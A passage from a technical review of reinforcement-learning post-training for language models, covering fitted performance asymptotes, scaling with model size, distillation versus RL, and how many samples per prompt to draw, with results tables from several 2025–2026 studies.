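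Some measurements support this account. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7B math model for 20 passes over one set of problems, with 8 samples per prompt. The share of training weight on problems the policy solved at least 7 times out of 8 rose from 16 to 64 percent. The pass rate on training problems kept rising after the validation pass rate had largely stopped improving, so much of the later compute went into problems the policy had nearly mastered.

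*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise found that the pass rate on training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. But the math-only policy of Cheng, Huang and colleagues raised pass@1024 on BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, from 34 to 51 percent.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) went past a predicted limit by giving the policy new problems. They tried to solve 3,323 math problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, starting with a 7B model that had already undergone large-scale RL for Lean. They fitted the sigmoid to the share of problems solved at least once during training and measured compute by the number of generated answers.

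Self-guided self-play uses three copies of the model. The first tries to prove theorems, the second writes easier problems related to those the first hasn't solved, and the third rates whether the new problems are relevant and clearly written. The second copy gets a higher reward when its problems are difficult but possible for the first to solve and when the third rates them highly.

Self-play passed the fitted asymptote of the team's best ordinary RL method in fewer than 80 rounds. Its own asymptote was 67.1 percent, about 7 points higher. After practicing on the problems for 200 rounds, the 7B policy had solved more of them than a 671B model from the same family could solve in four tries each. That practice gave the smaller policy an advantage in the comparison.

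The result is consistent with the sigmoid law, which assumes fixed training data. It shows that the 7B model could improve past the asymptote of ordinary RL. The measure also differs from the one Khatri and colleagues used. It counts a problem as solved after one correct proof, so the total can't fall, and it covers the training problems instead of new ones.

The quality of the new problems mattered. Without the copy that rates them, the problem writer produced long, convoluted theorems that the solver could often prove but that helped less with the original problems, and the fitted asymptote fell to 65.5 percent. A version that had no ratings and wrote problems without seeing the unsolved ones did no better than ordinary RL.

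CISPO, the loss Khatri and colleagues preferred, performed worst of the three ordinary RL methods that Bailey and colleagues tested. The policy's answers quickly became too uniform (entropy collapse). For most problems, the answers were then either all wrong or all correct, which left little to learn from. A recipe with a high asymptote for one model and set of problems may therefore have a low one for another.

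Preserving entropy, which keeps a model's answers varied, can delay a plateau. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) found that GRPO gained little after its first 100,000 training samples, while methods that preserved entropy improved for longer. Too much entropy was also harmful, and one of these methods got worse after 300,000 samples. Entropy alone does not predict performance. The ScaleRL runs with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update had almost the same entropy after each update, but the larger batch produced much better benchmark scores.

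Adding new tasks can help after repeating the old ones stops helping. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a second and third pass over 363 agent tasks didn't improve the policy and eventually made it worse. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer and reported higher performance limits with more training tasks. The kind of reward may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that performance on its benchmarks often stalled or declined under RL with verifiable rewards, but usually kept improving for longer with more detailed rubric scores.

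Some runs end without reaching a plateau. In *PRISM* (2026), which added a training stage between pretraining and RL, many math and coding scores were still rising after hundreds of RL updates. These curves may level off later, but fitting an asymptote to them would take much more guesswork than it did for the 100,000-hour run.

The fitted asymptote also depends on the starting model. It was 71 percent for the larger model that Khatri and colleagues trained and 61 percent for the 8B model. An asymptote therefore describes a combination of model, recipe and training problems. A developer can use it to decide when to stop adding compute to that combination, but changing the model, recipe or problems might still improve performance.

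### Gains on other tasks

Even an accurate forecast may apply only to problems like those in training. In the small-batch runs of Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after benchmark scores stalled.

Results diverged further on tasks less closely related to the training data. After 200 updates on math, the Qwen policy of Cheng, Huang and colleagues had changed as follows:

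| Test | Before RL | After RL on math |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5% | 87.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% |

In one ToolUse example, the original model made the requested call and stopped. The RL policy made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so its answer counted as wrong. Math training had the opposite effect on a Gemma model, raising its ToolUse score from 43.3 to 52.6 percent. A scaling curve for math would not have predicted either change.

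## Model size when answers can be checked

A fitted RL curve describes one policy, so it can't show how much a developer would gain by starting from a larger one. When a program checks the answers, larger policies usually finish with higher scores, but that doesn't necessarily mean they benefit more from RL. Benefit can be measured by the final score, the points gained, the share of errors removed, or the compute needed to achieve the gain. These measures can rank policies differently, since a policy that starts with few errors can remove a large share of them and still gain few points.

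### A power law from 0.5B to 72B

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO. The training set had about 50,000 math problems, sorted from easy to hard, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. The team ran each configuration three times and tested the trained models on 500 held-out problems.

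Their measure is the test loss L, the share of answers that are wrong. It follows the law

ln L = −k(N) · ln C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, C the RL compute, and E(N) a constant for each model. The slope k(N), which the team calls learning efficiency, sets how fast errors fall. Multiplying compute by 10 multiplies the errors by 10^(−k). A law of the same form holds with the amount of training data in place of compute.

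Larger models have steeper slopes, but the increase levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

K_max is the limit for very large models, and N_0 is the size at which the slope reaches half that limit.

To test the law, the team fitted it to models of up to 32B and predicted the slope for the 72B model. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the fit gave K_max = 0.152 and N_0 = 17.4 billion, so the predicted slope is 0.152 / (1 + 17.4/72) = 0.122. At that slope, ten times the compute would multiply the 72B model's errors by 10^(−0.122), or 0.75, raising a policy's accuracy from 50 percent to about 62 percent. The prediction was close to the slope of 0.114 given by coefficients fitted to the early part of the models' own runs.

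For a 7B model, the same formula gives a slope of 0.044, so ten times the compute removes 10 percent of the errors. Doubling the model size from 7B to 14B raises the slope by 55 percent, but doubling it from 72B to 144B would raise it by only 11 percent. Even for an infinitely large model, each tenfold increase in compute would remove no more than 30 percent of the errors.

That limit is uncertain, because the study included only one Qwen size above 32B and the formula assumes that the slope levels off. The law also has no formula for E(N). It can predict how fast a larger model's errors will fall, but predicting its score requires measuring that model first.

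The same equations fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, but with different coefficients. Increasing compute tenfold removes about 16 percent of errors for the 70B Llama model and 21 percent for the instruction-tuned 72B Qwen model. A developer would therefore have to refit the equations for each model family.

At equal RL compute, larger models generally made fewer errors. At small compute budgets, however, the 32B model beat the 72B model because each update took less compute, so it could be trained for more updates. These comparisons leave out pretraining compute, which is much higher for the larger models.

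### Four measures of the same runs

The power law has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would remove every error. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an alternative S-shaped curve, which levels off at a loss that depends on model size. They estimated the largest possible gain by fitting this curve to the first 30 percent of each base model's run.

| Policy | Final pass rate | Largest gain in points (fitted) | Share of errors removed | Errors removed by tenfold compute |
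|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.2% | 7.3 | 8% | 5% |
| 7B | 33.8% | 18.8 | 22% | 10% |
| 14B | 45.0% | 25.2 | 31% | 14% |
| 32B | 54.0% | 32.8 | 42% | 20% |
| 72B | 60.7% | 30.8 | 44% | 25% |

The share of errors removed is a rough estimate that assumes each policy reached its full fitted gain by the end of training. The last column uses the power law.

All four measures rise with size up to 32B. From 32B to 72B, the gain in points falls slightly while the other three keep rising. A reader who saw only the gain in points could conclude that the 72B policy benefited less.

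The slope is also an imperfect measure of learning speed. On the S-shaped curve, policies made half of their gain after 3,600 to 5,900 training problems, with no clear trend by size. The larger policies' errors fell more steeply mainly because RL could remove a larger share of them. Larger policies also needed more compute to reach the halfway point. If answers were equally long, the 72B policy needed about 16 times as much as the 7B policy.

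Small policies may gain less partly because they rarely find a correct answer to learn from. If GRPO samples a group of 16 answers per prompt, a policy that solves a problem 2 percent of the time gets all 16 wrong in 72 percent of groups, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. At a 15 percent solve rate, this happens in only 7 percent of groups.

The gains were mostly limited to math. Scores on code and science hardly changed at any size, and some of the larger models, particularly the 14B ones, got worse at logic puzzles.

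### Active and total parameters

All of these models are dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active, and their number largely determines the FLOP per token. The model's memory needs depend on its total number of parameters.

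Khatri and colleagues trained such a model, Llama 4 Scout, with the same recipe as their 8B dense model. Scout has 16 experts and 17 billion active parameters out of 109 billion, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute. Its asymptote was 71 percent, well above the 8B model's, which was 64.5 percent even with larger batches.

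Scout's advantage came largely from its higher asymptote, which let it pass the 8B model while Scout still had room to improve. It did not necessarily approach its asymptote faster. Scout took about 4,200 GPU-hours to make half of its gain, while the 8B model took 2,500 with the standard batch and 10,900 with the larger one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Tan and colleagues tested only dense models, so it's unclear which parameter count to use in their law. With their base-model coefficients, increasing compute tenfold would remove 16 percent of errors for a 17B model and 26 percent for a 109B model.

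Fewer than 2 percent of Scout's answers hit the length limit, which was a common source of instability in the 8B model's runs. But training sometimes diverged with GSPO, a loss that corrects for policy changes over whole answers instead of single tokens. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8B runs but not Scout's, so a recipe that works on a small model can still fail on a larger one.

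### Choosing a size for a fixed budget

A larger policy uses more compute per token, so a fixed compute budget allows fewer updates. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, published in July 2026, studies this tradeoff with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B. The researchers trained them on math problems with GRPO and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The policy generated two samples of up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt. Depending on the size of the added matrices, the 1.5B policy received 46 to 65 updates at the smallest of three budgets, and the 7B policy received 10 to 14.

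The study found no single best model size. The best choice depended on the budget, the type of reward, how the run divided its compute, and the test. For the 3B policy, it reports these best allocations:

| Source of reward | Share of compute spent on updates |
|---|---|
| Rules that check the answer, with or without partial credit | about 72% |
| Process reward model (scores the steps of a solution), or a cheaper substitute | 44–45% |

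These shares may mostly reflect how the researchers counted compute. The paper estimates that a LoRA update takes about 85 percent as much compute as a full one, or 5.1N FLOP per token instead of 6N. Generation takes another 2N. Any run that trains once on every generated token would then spend 5.1/7.1, or 72 percent, of its compute on updates. Running a 7B process reward model over a 3B policy's answers would lower that share to about 43 percent, even with identical training. The researchers caution that the lower share doesn't mean process reward models need less learning.

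Compute allocation also had little effect in the study's statistical check. In the experiments that varied model size, the most accurate predictions for left-out runs came from assuming the same reward for every allocation. On 250 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, the best 3B run with a process reward model averaged 71.4 percent, and the best with a right-or-wrong reward averaged 70.8 percent. With 500 questions, each average has a standard error of about 2 points. The study gives good reason to report how a run divides its compute, but little basis for recommending a particular division.

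### Why results differ under a learned reward

In Tan and colleagues' results, the fitted gains rose as model size increased from 7B to 32B. Hou and colleagues, who used a learned reward, found the opposite trend, with the average gain falling from 4.4 points for their 9B policy to 1.9 points for their 200B policy. Both gains are in points, so different measures don't explain the disagreement.

The range of model sizes may be part of the explanation. The gain in the math study had stopped growing by 72B, while the learned-reward study went up to 200B. The math policies also had more room to improve. Subtracting the fitted gains from the final scores suggests that they started at roughly 15 percent correct at 7B and 30 percent at 72B.

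The kind of reward could also matter, because a checking program, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy's answers improve. But the two studies also used different models, prompts and training recipes, so someone would have to train the same set of policies with both kinds of reward to isolate the reward's effect.

### When a small policy should learn from a larger one

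A developer who needs a small model can also train it on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In the simplest form, the small model, or student, imitates answers written by the larger model, or teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and training makes each token more or less likely based on the teacher's probabilities. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a program that checks the final answer gives only one score for the whole response.

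*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with RL on a 32B Qwen2.5 model. After more than 10,000 RL steps, the model scored well below on every benchmark a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen team found a similar advantage for distillation at 8B, where on-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours and RL reached 67.6 percent with 17,920. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but one teacher can be used to train many students.

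These comparisons don't show whether the teacher's size or its own RL training made the difference. To test this, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, used the same pool of problems with known answers either to train the student directly with GRPO or to train the teacher with GRPO and then distill it into the student. The table shows the results on MATH-500 and, for the Qwen3 student, on AIME 2024.

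| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B student, 8B teacher: MATH-500 | Same student and teacher: AIME 2024 | Llama 8B student, 70B teacher: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the teacher before RL | 71.5% | 15.0% | 55.4% |
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 59.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher after RL | 79.3% | 25.2% | 62.1% |

The students therefore learned more from their own RL than from a larger teacher that had not been trained with RL. The same ordering held for a 7B student on programming tasks. However, the experiment fixed the number of labeled problems, not the compute, and RL on a larger teacher uses more compute.

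The distillation method also matters. Sang and colleagues first trained a 1.7B student to imitate the teacher's answers, then used on-policy distillation. The student scored 79.3 percent on MATH-500 with both stages, 77.6 percent without the first, and 76.0 percent without the second. They argue that without the first stage, the student's answers are too unlike the teacher's for the feedback to be stable.

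A larger or stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In the same study, distilling from an RL-trained 14B teacher gave a MATH-500 score of 78.6 percent, slightly below the result with the 8B teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 4B teacher trained with GRPO gave a 1.7B student misleading guidance and limited how much it could improve, while a GRPO-trained teacher of the student's own size produced the best final result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small students often learn better from the shorter reasoning of smaller teachers.

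The student also limits how much distillation can help. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), on-policy distillation raised every student's single-attempt accuracy, but never to the level the student could already reach with many attempts. The gains came from problems the student could already solve some of the time, and smaller students stayed farther below the teacher.

RL on the small model makes more sense when no suitable teacher exists. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO without distillation to teach a 0.8B model to answer questions with a search tool. The model's average exact-match rate rose from 9 percent to between 27 and 31 percent, and the best run reached 35 percent. Rewards with partial credit worked better than a reward for exact matches alone, even when the test counted only exact matches. Partial credit can reward some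 wrong answers more than others, so it may help a small policy that rarely gets an answer exactly right.

RL can also follow distillation. Sang and colleagues distilled the 1.7B student using half of the problems, then ran GRPO on the other half. The student's MATH-500 score rose from 75.4 to 78.5 percent, while further training on the first half added only 0.3 points. Giving the second half to the teacher instead was 0.8 points better.

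Improvements can also pass from small models to larger ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained students on the change that RL had made to a small teacher, rather than to imitate the teacher itself. This improved students that were already stronger than the teacher. A developer might therefore run the compute-heavy trial and error of RL on a small model and transfer the result to a larger one.

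## More prompts or more samples per prompt

An update of 512 rollouts can use one answer to each of 512 prompts or 16 answers to each of 32. GRPO runs usually draw 8 to 64 answers per prompt, although a simple statistical argument favors one. The ProRL policy that had stopped improving with 16 answers per prompt started improving again with 512 answers per prompt.

### The case for one sample per prompt

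An update estimates the average gradient over all possible prompts and answers from the few in the batch. The estimate is noisy because prompts differ from one another and because the policy's answers to any one prompt differ too. Let σ_p² be the variance between prompts and σ_r² the variance between answers to the same prompt. With B_p prompts and n samples per prompt, the estimate has a variance of

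σ_p²/B_p + σ_r²/(B_p · n)

Adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding samples per prompt reduces only the noise from the answers. If both variances equal 1, 512 prompts with one sample each give a variance of 0.004, and 32 prompts with 16 samples each give 0.033, more than eight times as much.

Extra samples do save some compute, because the policy can read a prompt once and reuse the result for every answer. Let c_prompt be the cost of reading a prompt and c_answer the cost of generating an answer and training on it. An update with a budget of S can then afford B_p = S / (c_prompt + n · c_answer) prompts, and its variance is

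(1/S) · (σ_p² + σ_r²/n) · (c_prompt + n · c_answer)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on n. One is n · σ_p² · c_answer, which grows with n, and the other is σ_r² · c_prompt / n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n* = √((c_prompt/c_answer) · (σ_r²/σ_p²))

If the result is below 1, a single sample is best.

Tang and colleagues derived this rule in their work on generalization under reward shift. They applied it to estimates of a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, not to the gradient, but the algebra is the same for any average with these two sources of noise. The rule holds for learned and verifiable rewards. They also give a more cautious version that uses only the range of the rewards instead of the two variances. Under that version, the best number of samples per prompt is (c_prompt/c_answer)^(2/3), which again means one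 sample whenever generating an answer takes more compute than reading the prompt.

For a typical reasoning problem, the best number of samples per prompt, n*, is small. If the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer 2,000, the prompt takes at most 0.1 times as much compute as the answer, because reading a token takes about as many FLOP as generating one. The variances of right-or-wrong rewards are a rough guide to those of the gradients. If the problems' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, σ_p² is 1/12 and σ_r² is 1/6, so n* is 0.45. Even if every pass rate lay between 40 and 60 percent, n* would be only 2.7. n* is large mainly when prompts are long and answers short. For 200-token answers about a 20,000-token document, it is about 14 if pass rates are again spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

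### Why group methods need several samples

GRPO can't use one sample per prompt, because the group's mean would be the answer's own reward and every advantage would be zero. The derivation that favors one sample per prompt assumes that each answer contributes to the gradient independently, but in GRPO each answer's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group.

A small group also gives an unreliable baseline. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and draws n answers to it, the noise those answers add to the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). For a fixed total number of rollouts, the noise from answers is therefore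 n/(n − 1) times what it would be with very large groups. This factor is 2 for groups of 2, 1.33 for groups of 4, 1.07 for groups of 16 and 1.01 for groups of 128. A better baseline is thus a good reason to draw 8 or 16 samples per prompt, but hardly a reason to draw 128.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, without which GRPO learns nothing from the problem. The probability of mixed outcomes is

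1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Pass rate | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For a problem that the policy solves 1 percent of the time, raising n from 16 to 128 makes a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, almost five times as likely, but it uses eight times as many rollouts. If 2,048 rollouts are spent on such problems, groups of 16 produce about 19 mixed groups and groups of 128 produce fewer than 12, though both yield about 20 correct answers. If the training set is small and problems come up repeatedly, sampling one problem 16 times on eight occasions yields as many correct answers, on average, as sampling it 128 times at once.

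The need for mixed outcomes therefore rules out very small groups on hard problems, but it doesn't explain why very large groups would be worth the extra compute. Mixed outcomes matter even less in preference RLHF, because reward-model scores hardly ever tie. Hou and colleagues, who used a learned reward, got most of the benefit from the first 4 to 8 samples per prompt.

### Gains on one problem that undo another

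In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues propose another reason for large groups. In an idealized model with a single problem, extra compute should go to more updates instead of more samples. Their experiments showed the opposite, which they attribute to interference between problems. The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes correct answers to one problem more likely can make correct answers to another less likely.

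One experiment looked for interference between problems by comparing runs with 8 and 128 samples per prompt after equal amounts of compute. In one training set, the starting model solved each problem between 30 and 60 percent of the time, but after training it almost never solved some of them. Pass rates were more even with 128 samples, while the run with 8 tended to leave problems either mostly solved or mostly unsolved. On a harder set, the run with 128 samples left fewer problems with no correct answers, while the run with 8 mainly made the policy more consistent on a smaller group of problems.

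A plausible explanation is that a few samples give a noisy estimate for each problem, so the update gives too much weight to problems that happened to produce correct answers. More samples would make the update more balanced. The pass rates are consistent with this explanation, but they don't directly show that the gradients of different problems conflicted.

### How the best number changes with the budget

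The *IsoCompute Playbook*, published in March 2026, is the largest study of this choice. It used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and three base models, and all its rewards were right-or-wrong scores. In the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of math problems. The easy set had 6,000 problems with starting pass rates of 30 to 60 percent, and the hard set had 5,000 with starting pass rates of at most 6.25 percent.

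They tried 32 to 1,024 prompts per batch and 8 to 2,048 samples per prompt, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard one. Batches of such different sizes need different learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The team increased the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per update. In their tests, the model learned slowly from large batches when the learning rate was constant, and training became unstable when the rate was proportional to batch size.

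For each number of samples per prompt, n, the researchers plotted the score on held-out problems against the total number of rollouts. They found which n gave the best score at each rollout budget. Runs with few samples per prompt improved quickly and leveled off early. Runs with many samples improved more slowly at first but for longer, so the best n rose with the budget.

With 32 prompts per batch, the best n on the easy set stopped rising at about 512, and even 2,048 samples did no better. On the hard set it stopped at a lower value, and runs with 512 samples finished with worse scores than runs with fewer, even though hard problems need more attempts to produce a correct answer. This happened because large groups use most of their rollouts on problems that the policy still can't solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where it has begun to succeed.

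The limit also depends on the model and the data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct benefited from more samples per prompt at high budgets too, but on easy problems their validation scores stopped improving or fell at 128 samples. The best n was lower when the training set was small. Shorter sweeps with PPO and CISPO, without extensive retuning, showed the same general trend as GRPO. The rise in the best n with budget is therefore more general than the figure of 512, which is specific to one model and one set of problems.

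#### More samples or simply a larger batch?

Raising n while keeping B_p at 32 also makes the whole batch larger, so these results alone can't separate the effect of more samples per prompt from the effect of a larger batch. With 1,024 prompts per batch, the best n appeared to level off at only 16, which gives 16,384 rollouts per update, the same number as 32 prompts with 512 samples each. The researchers suspect that their cap on batch size explains the lower n, and they leave open how B_p and n interact.

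A separate set of experiments fixed the batch at 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 rollouts, so more samples per prompt meant fewer prompts. On the easy set, short runs did better with more prompts and longer runs with more samples per prompt. This suggests that extra samples per prompt help on problems of moderate difficulty. On the hard set, the best number of samples per prompt rose and fell irregularly as the number of updates grew.

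The team also measured how much the validation score changed when they varied one factor and held the other fixed:

| Factor varied | Range of scores, easy set | Range of scores, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt (n) | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Prompts per batch (B_p) | 1.9% | 2.2% |

On the easy set, n mattered almost five times as much as B_p. On the hard set, both had similar, fairly small effects. The researchers therefore recommend choosing n to suit the budget, using the smallest B_p that keeps training stable, and spending the rest on more updates. This advice doesn't account for training time, so a developer with many idle GPUs and a deadline may prefer larger batches to more updates.

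#### The goal affects the best number

The best n also depends on whether the developer wants a policy that solves more problems at least occasionally or one that solves the same problems more reliably. Cheng and colleagues used pass@4 to measure how many problems the policy solves at least occasionally, and worst@4 to measure how reliably it solves them.

On the easy set, worst@4 needed more samples per prompt than pass@4 did. The policy could already solve most of those problems occasionally, so extra samples mainly made it more consistent. On the hard set, pass@4 needed more samples than worst@4 because the policy first had to find rare correct answers. The two metrics conflicted most on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. On those problems, pass@4 kept rising with more samples per prompt, but worst@4 peaked at 64 samples and was lower at 256. Choosing the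 number of samples by average pass rate therefore means some compromise between the two metrics.

### Why another large study found little difference

Khatri and colleagues kept each update at 768 rollouts and varied only the split between prompts and samples per prompt. The table gives the fitted curve for each run, where B is the steepness and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts per batch | Asymptote | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
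|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 58.5% | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 16 | 48 | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 24 | 32 | 59.0% | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| 32 | 24 | 59.5% | 2.07 | 2,936 |

The asymptotes for 8 and 16 samples per prompt differ by slightly more than the study's 2-point margin of error, but those for 24 and 32 lie between them, so there is no trend. The team concluded that for a batch of moderate size, the split between prompts and samples per prompt hardly matters, but said clearer differences might appear in batches of 2,000 rollouts or more.

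This result conflicts less with the *IsoCompute Playbook* than it seems to. Khatri and colleagues varied n by a factor of 4, compared with 256 in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, and they kept the total batch size fixed, so more samples per prompt meant fewer prompts. When n and B_p matter about equally, as they did on the hard set, trading one for the other should change little. Enlarging the whole batch helped in both studies.

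The recipes also differed. Khatri and colleagues excluded groups whose samples all received the same reward from the update, and stopped using a problem once the policy solved it at least 90 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues did neither in their main runs. These steps reduce the influence of problems the policy can learn little from, which may make the choice of n less important.

On easy problems with a fixed batch, the *IsoCompute Playbook* found that longer runs did better with more samples per prompt, but in the long runs of Khatri and colleagues, 32 samples did no better than 8. This difference is unexplained, but the smallest fixed batch in the *IsoCompute Playbook* was 4,096 rollouts, compared with 768 in the other study, so the advantage may appear only somewhere above 768. For batches of about 768 rollouts, anything from 8 to 32 samples per prompt looks reasonable. A developer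 who can run several thousand rollouts per update has more reason to test more samples per prompt.

### Giving some prompts more samples than others

In these experiments, every prompt in a run got the same number of samples. That wastes rollouts, because the policy solves some problems every time and never solves others. Several methods from 2026 use right-or-wrong rewards to estimate which prompts would benefit most from extra samples.

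#### Testing prompts before spending more on them

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed Pilot-Commit, a method based on the calculation that a GRPO update tends to be largest when half of a group's answers are correct. With a group size of 64, the policy first writes 16 answers to each of 384 prompts. The method postpones prompts that the policy solves less than 12.5 percent of the time and skips those it solves more than 75 percent of the time. It then samples 48 more answers to each of 128 remaining prompts. The method permanently removes a prompt from the training set if all of its first answers are correct.

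The team trained four policies on math and counted the rollouts that each method needed to reach a given average accuracy:

| Policy | Samples per prompt | Target accuracy | GRPO rollouts | Pilot-Commit rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 44.0% | 15.97 million | 10.57 million | 1.5 |
| 4B | 64 | 47.3% | 2.50 million | 1.66 million | 1.5 |
| 8B | 64 | 47.3% | 1.56 million | 1.04 million | 1.5 |
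| 14B | 64 | 57.0% | 4.10 million | 2.15 million | 1.9 |
| 1.5B | 16 | 41.3% | 1.97 million | 1.93 million | 1.0 |
| 4B | 16 | 45.0% | 0.73 million | 0.51 million | 1.4 |
| 8B | 16 | 47.1% | 0.63 million | 0.47 million | 1.3 |
| 14B | 16 | 54.3% | 0.52 million | 0.51 million | 1.0 |

The savings grow with group size because each skipped prompt avoids more rollouts. With 16 samples per prompt, the pilot stage uses half of the group, so skipping a prompt avoids only the other half.

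The table also shows that reducing the group size can save more rollouts than Pilot-Commit does. For the 8B policy, ordinary GRPO reached 47.1 percent accuracy with 0.63 million rollouts in groups of 16, and 47.3 percent with 1.56 million in groups of 64. But for the other three policies, the accuracy targets for large groups were 2 to 3 points higher. Small groups used fewer rollouts, while large ones reached higher accuracy, as the *IsoCompute Playbook* would predict.

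Pilot-Commit generates more rollouts per update, so each step takes longer. For the 14B policy with 64 samples, a step took 299 seconds, compared with 248 for ordinary GRPO. But Pilot-Commit reached the target in about 175 steps, while GRPO needed about 500. This works out to roughly 15 hours of training instead of 34.

Final accuracy was about the same without the method's upper limit of 75 percent. Permanently removing solved problems cut the rollouts per step by 23 percent without lowering peak accuracy, even though solved problems don't always stay solved. In an ordinary GRPO run, 81 percent of the problems that the policy solved every time in the second pass were still fully solved in the third. Some of the other 19 percent may have changed status by chance, since a single wrong answer is enough.

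#### Predicting which prompts are uncertain

Pilot answers use up rollouts even on prompts the method rejects. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by predicting each problem's pass rate from recent results on that problem and on similar ones. Their method, VIP, divides the batch's rollouts among the problems to minimize the total noise in the update. With RLOO, this means making n − 1 proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where n is a problem's number of rollouts and p is its predicted pass rate. If two problems with predicted pass rates of 50 and 10 percent share 18 rollouts, the first gets 11 and the second gets 7.

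VIP added about 1 percent to training time. With an average of 8 samples per prompt, it raised the mean AIME 2024 score of a 1.5B model trained with RLOO from 3.4 to 9.7 percent. It also raised the score of a 7B model trained with a variant of GRPO from 19.0 to 23.7 percent on the same test, but left that model's AIME 2025 score at 10.0 percent.

Comparing VIP with uniform allocation at twice as many rollouts gives a rough estimate of the savings. Across three models, two algorithms and two years of the AIME, VIP with 8 samples matched or beat uniform allocation with 16 in 10 of 12 comparisons of mean score. These comparisons are noisy, however, since doubling the rollouts with uniform allocation lowered one 7B model's score from 18.0 to 14.8 percent.

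Minimizing noise also does not necessarily maximize learning. VIP gives few samples to a problem with a 1 percent pass rate, because most of the problem's groups would contribute nothing to the gradient and so add little noise. Pilot-Commit sets such problems aside for a later pass. Both methods therefore concentrate on problems the policy solves more often, and may do little to improve it on the hardest ones.

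#### Spreading the budget over the whole run

VIP takes the size of each batch as given and decides only how to divide it. *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets one rollout budget for the whole run. It always draws 8 samples at a time, but chooses which prompts to sample, how often to return to them, and how much of the budget to use at each stage of training.

CERO keeps a running estimate of how varied each prompt's rewards will be and assumes that repeated training on one prompt brings diminishing returns. It also keeps a threshold that rises when a round uses more than its average share of the rollout budget and falls when it uses less. A prompt can get more samples only if its estimated value exceeds the threshold. With equal budgets, CERO had the highest average score over five math tests for each of three models. Adjusting the number of rollouts during training also worked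 better than using the same number in every round or following a schedule fixed in advance.

None of these experiments tested rewards learned from human preferences. When answers are scored right or wrong, rewards vary only on prompts that the policy solves some of the time. With a reward model, the variation may come from the model's own errors, and extra samples would then go to the prompts it scores least reliably. Kim and colleagues name learned reward models as the most immediate open problem for their method.

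### When a critic can replace extra samples

PPO judges each answer with a critic instead of comparing it with a group of answers, so it can use a single answer per prompt. The disadvantage is that the critic takes extra compute to run and train, and its predictions may be wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), from Scale AI, compares PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO used one rollout per prompt, and GRPO usually used 16.

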